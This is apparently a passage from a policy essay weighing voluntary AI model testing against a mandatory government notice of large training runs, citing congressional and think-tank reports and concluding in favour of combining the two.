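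These points are strongest for testing and incident reports, where the government needs a company's cooperation and judgment. They are weaker for a short notice that a company is training a model of a certain size. Such a notice requires little judgment and no admission of fault, and it would hardly burden a company that is willing to hand over the model itself.

### The case for a binding notice

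A voluntary system works only while companies have no reason to leave it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The companies most likely to stay out are those with something to hide and newcomers that officials have not heard of. Either would be easier to miss if it trained its models abroad.

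The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* found that developers had no clear channel for telling the government about dangerous abilities, apart from the reports Biden's order required. It warned that a new administration might abolish those reports, and Trump then did. Nearly two years later, the incident-reporting system now under construction may supply part of that channel.

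Events since June have also weakened the claim that voluntary arrangements protect companies from political pressure. Under a published rule, a developer would at least know what its obligations are and to whom. Under an unpublished framework, officials can ask one company for more than another, and neither company can easily prove it. The testers are also less independent than they were. The Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

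A company can still lie in a binding notice, and a notice based on training operations will miss efficient models that stay below the threshold. It could also lead to the licensing its opponents fear, although the United States already has something close to licensing without such a notice.

The stronger case is for combining a short mandatory notice that a large training run is coming with voluntary testing of the finished model. The notice would tell officials which companies to approach, including those training overseas, and the testing would give them information about the model that a questionnaire can't. The Commerce Department could start with a one-off survey under section 705 while the Defense Production Act remains in force.
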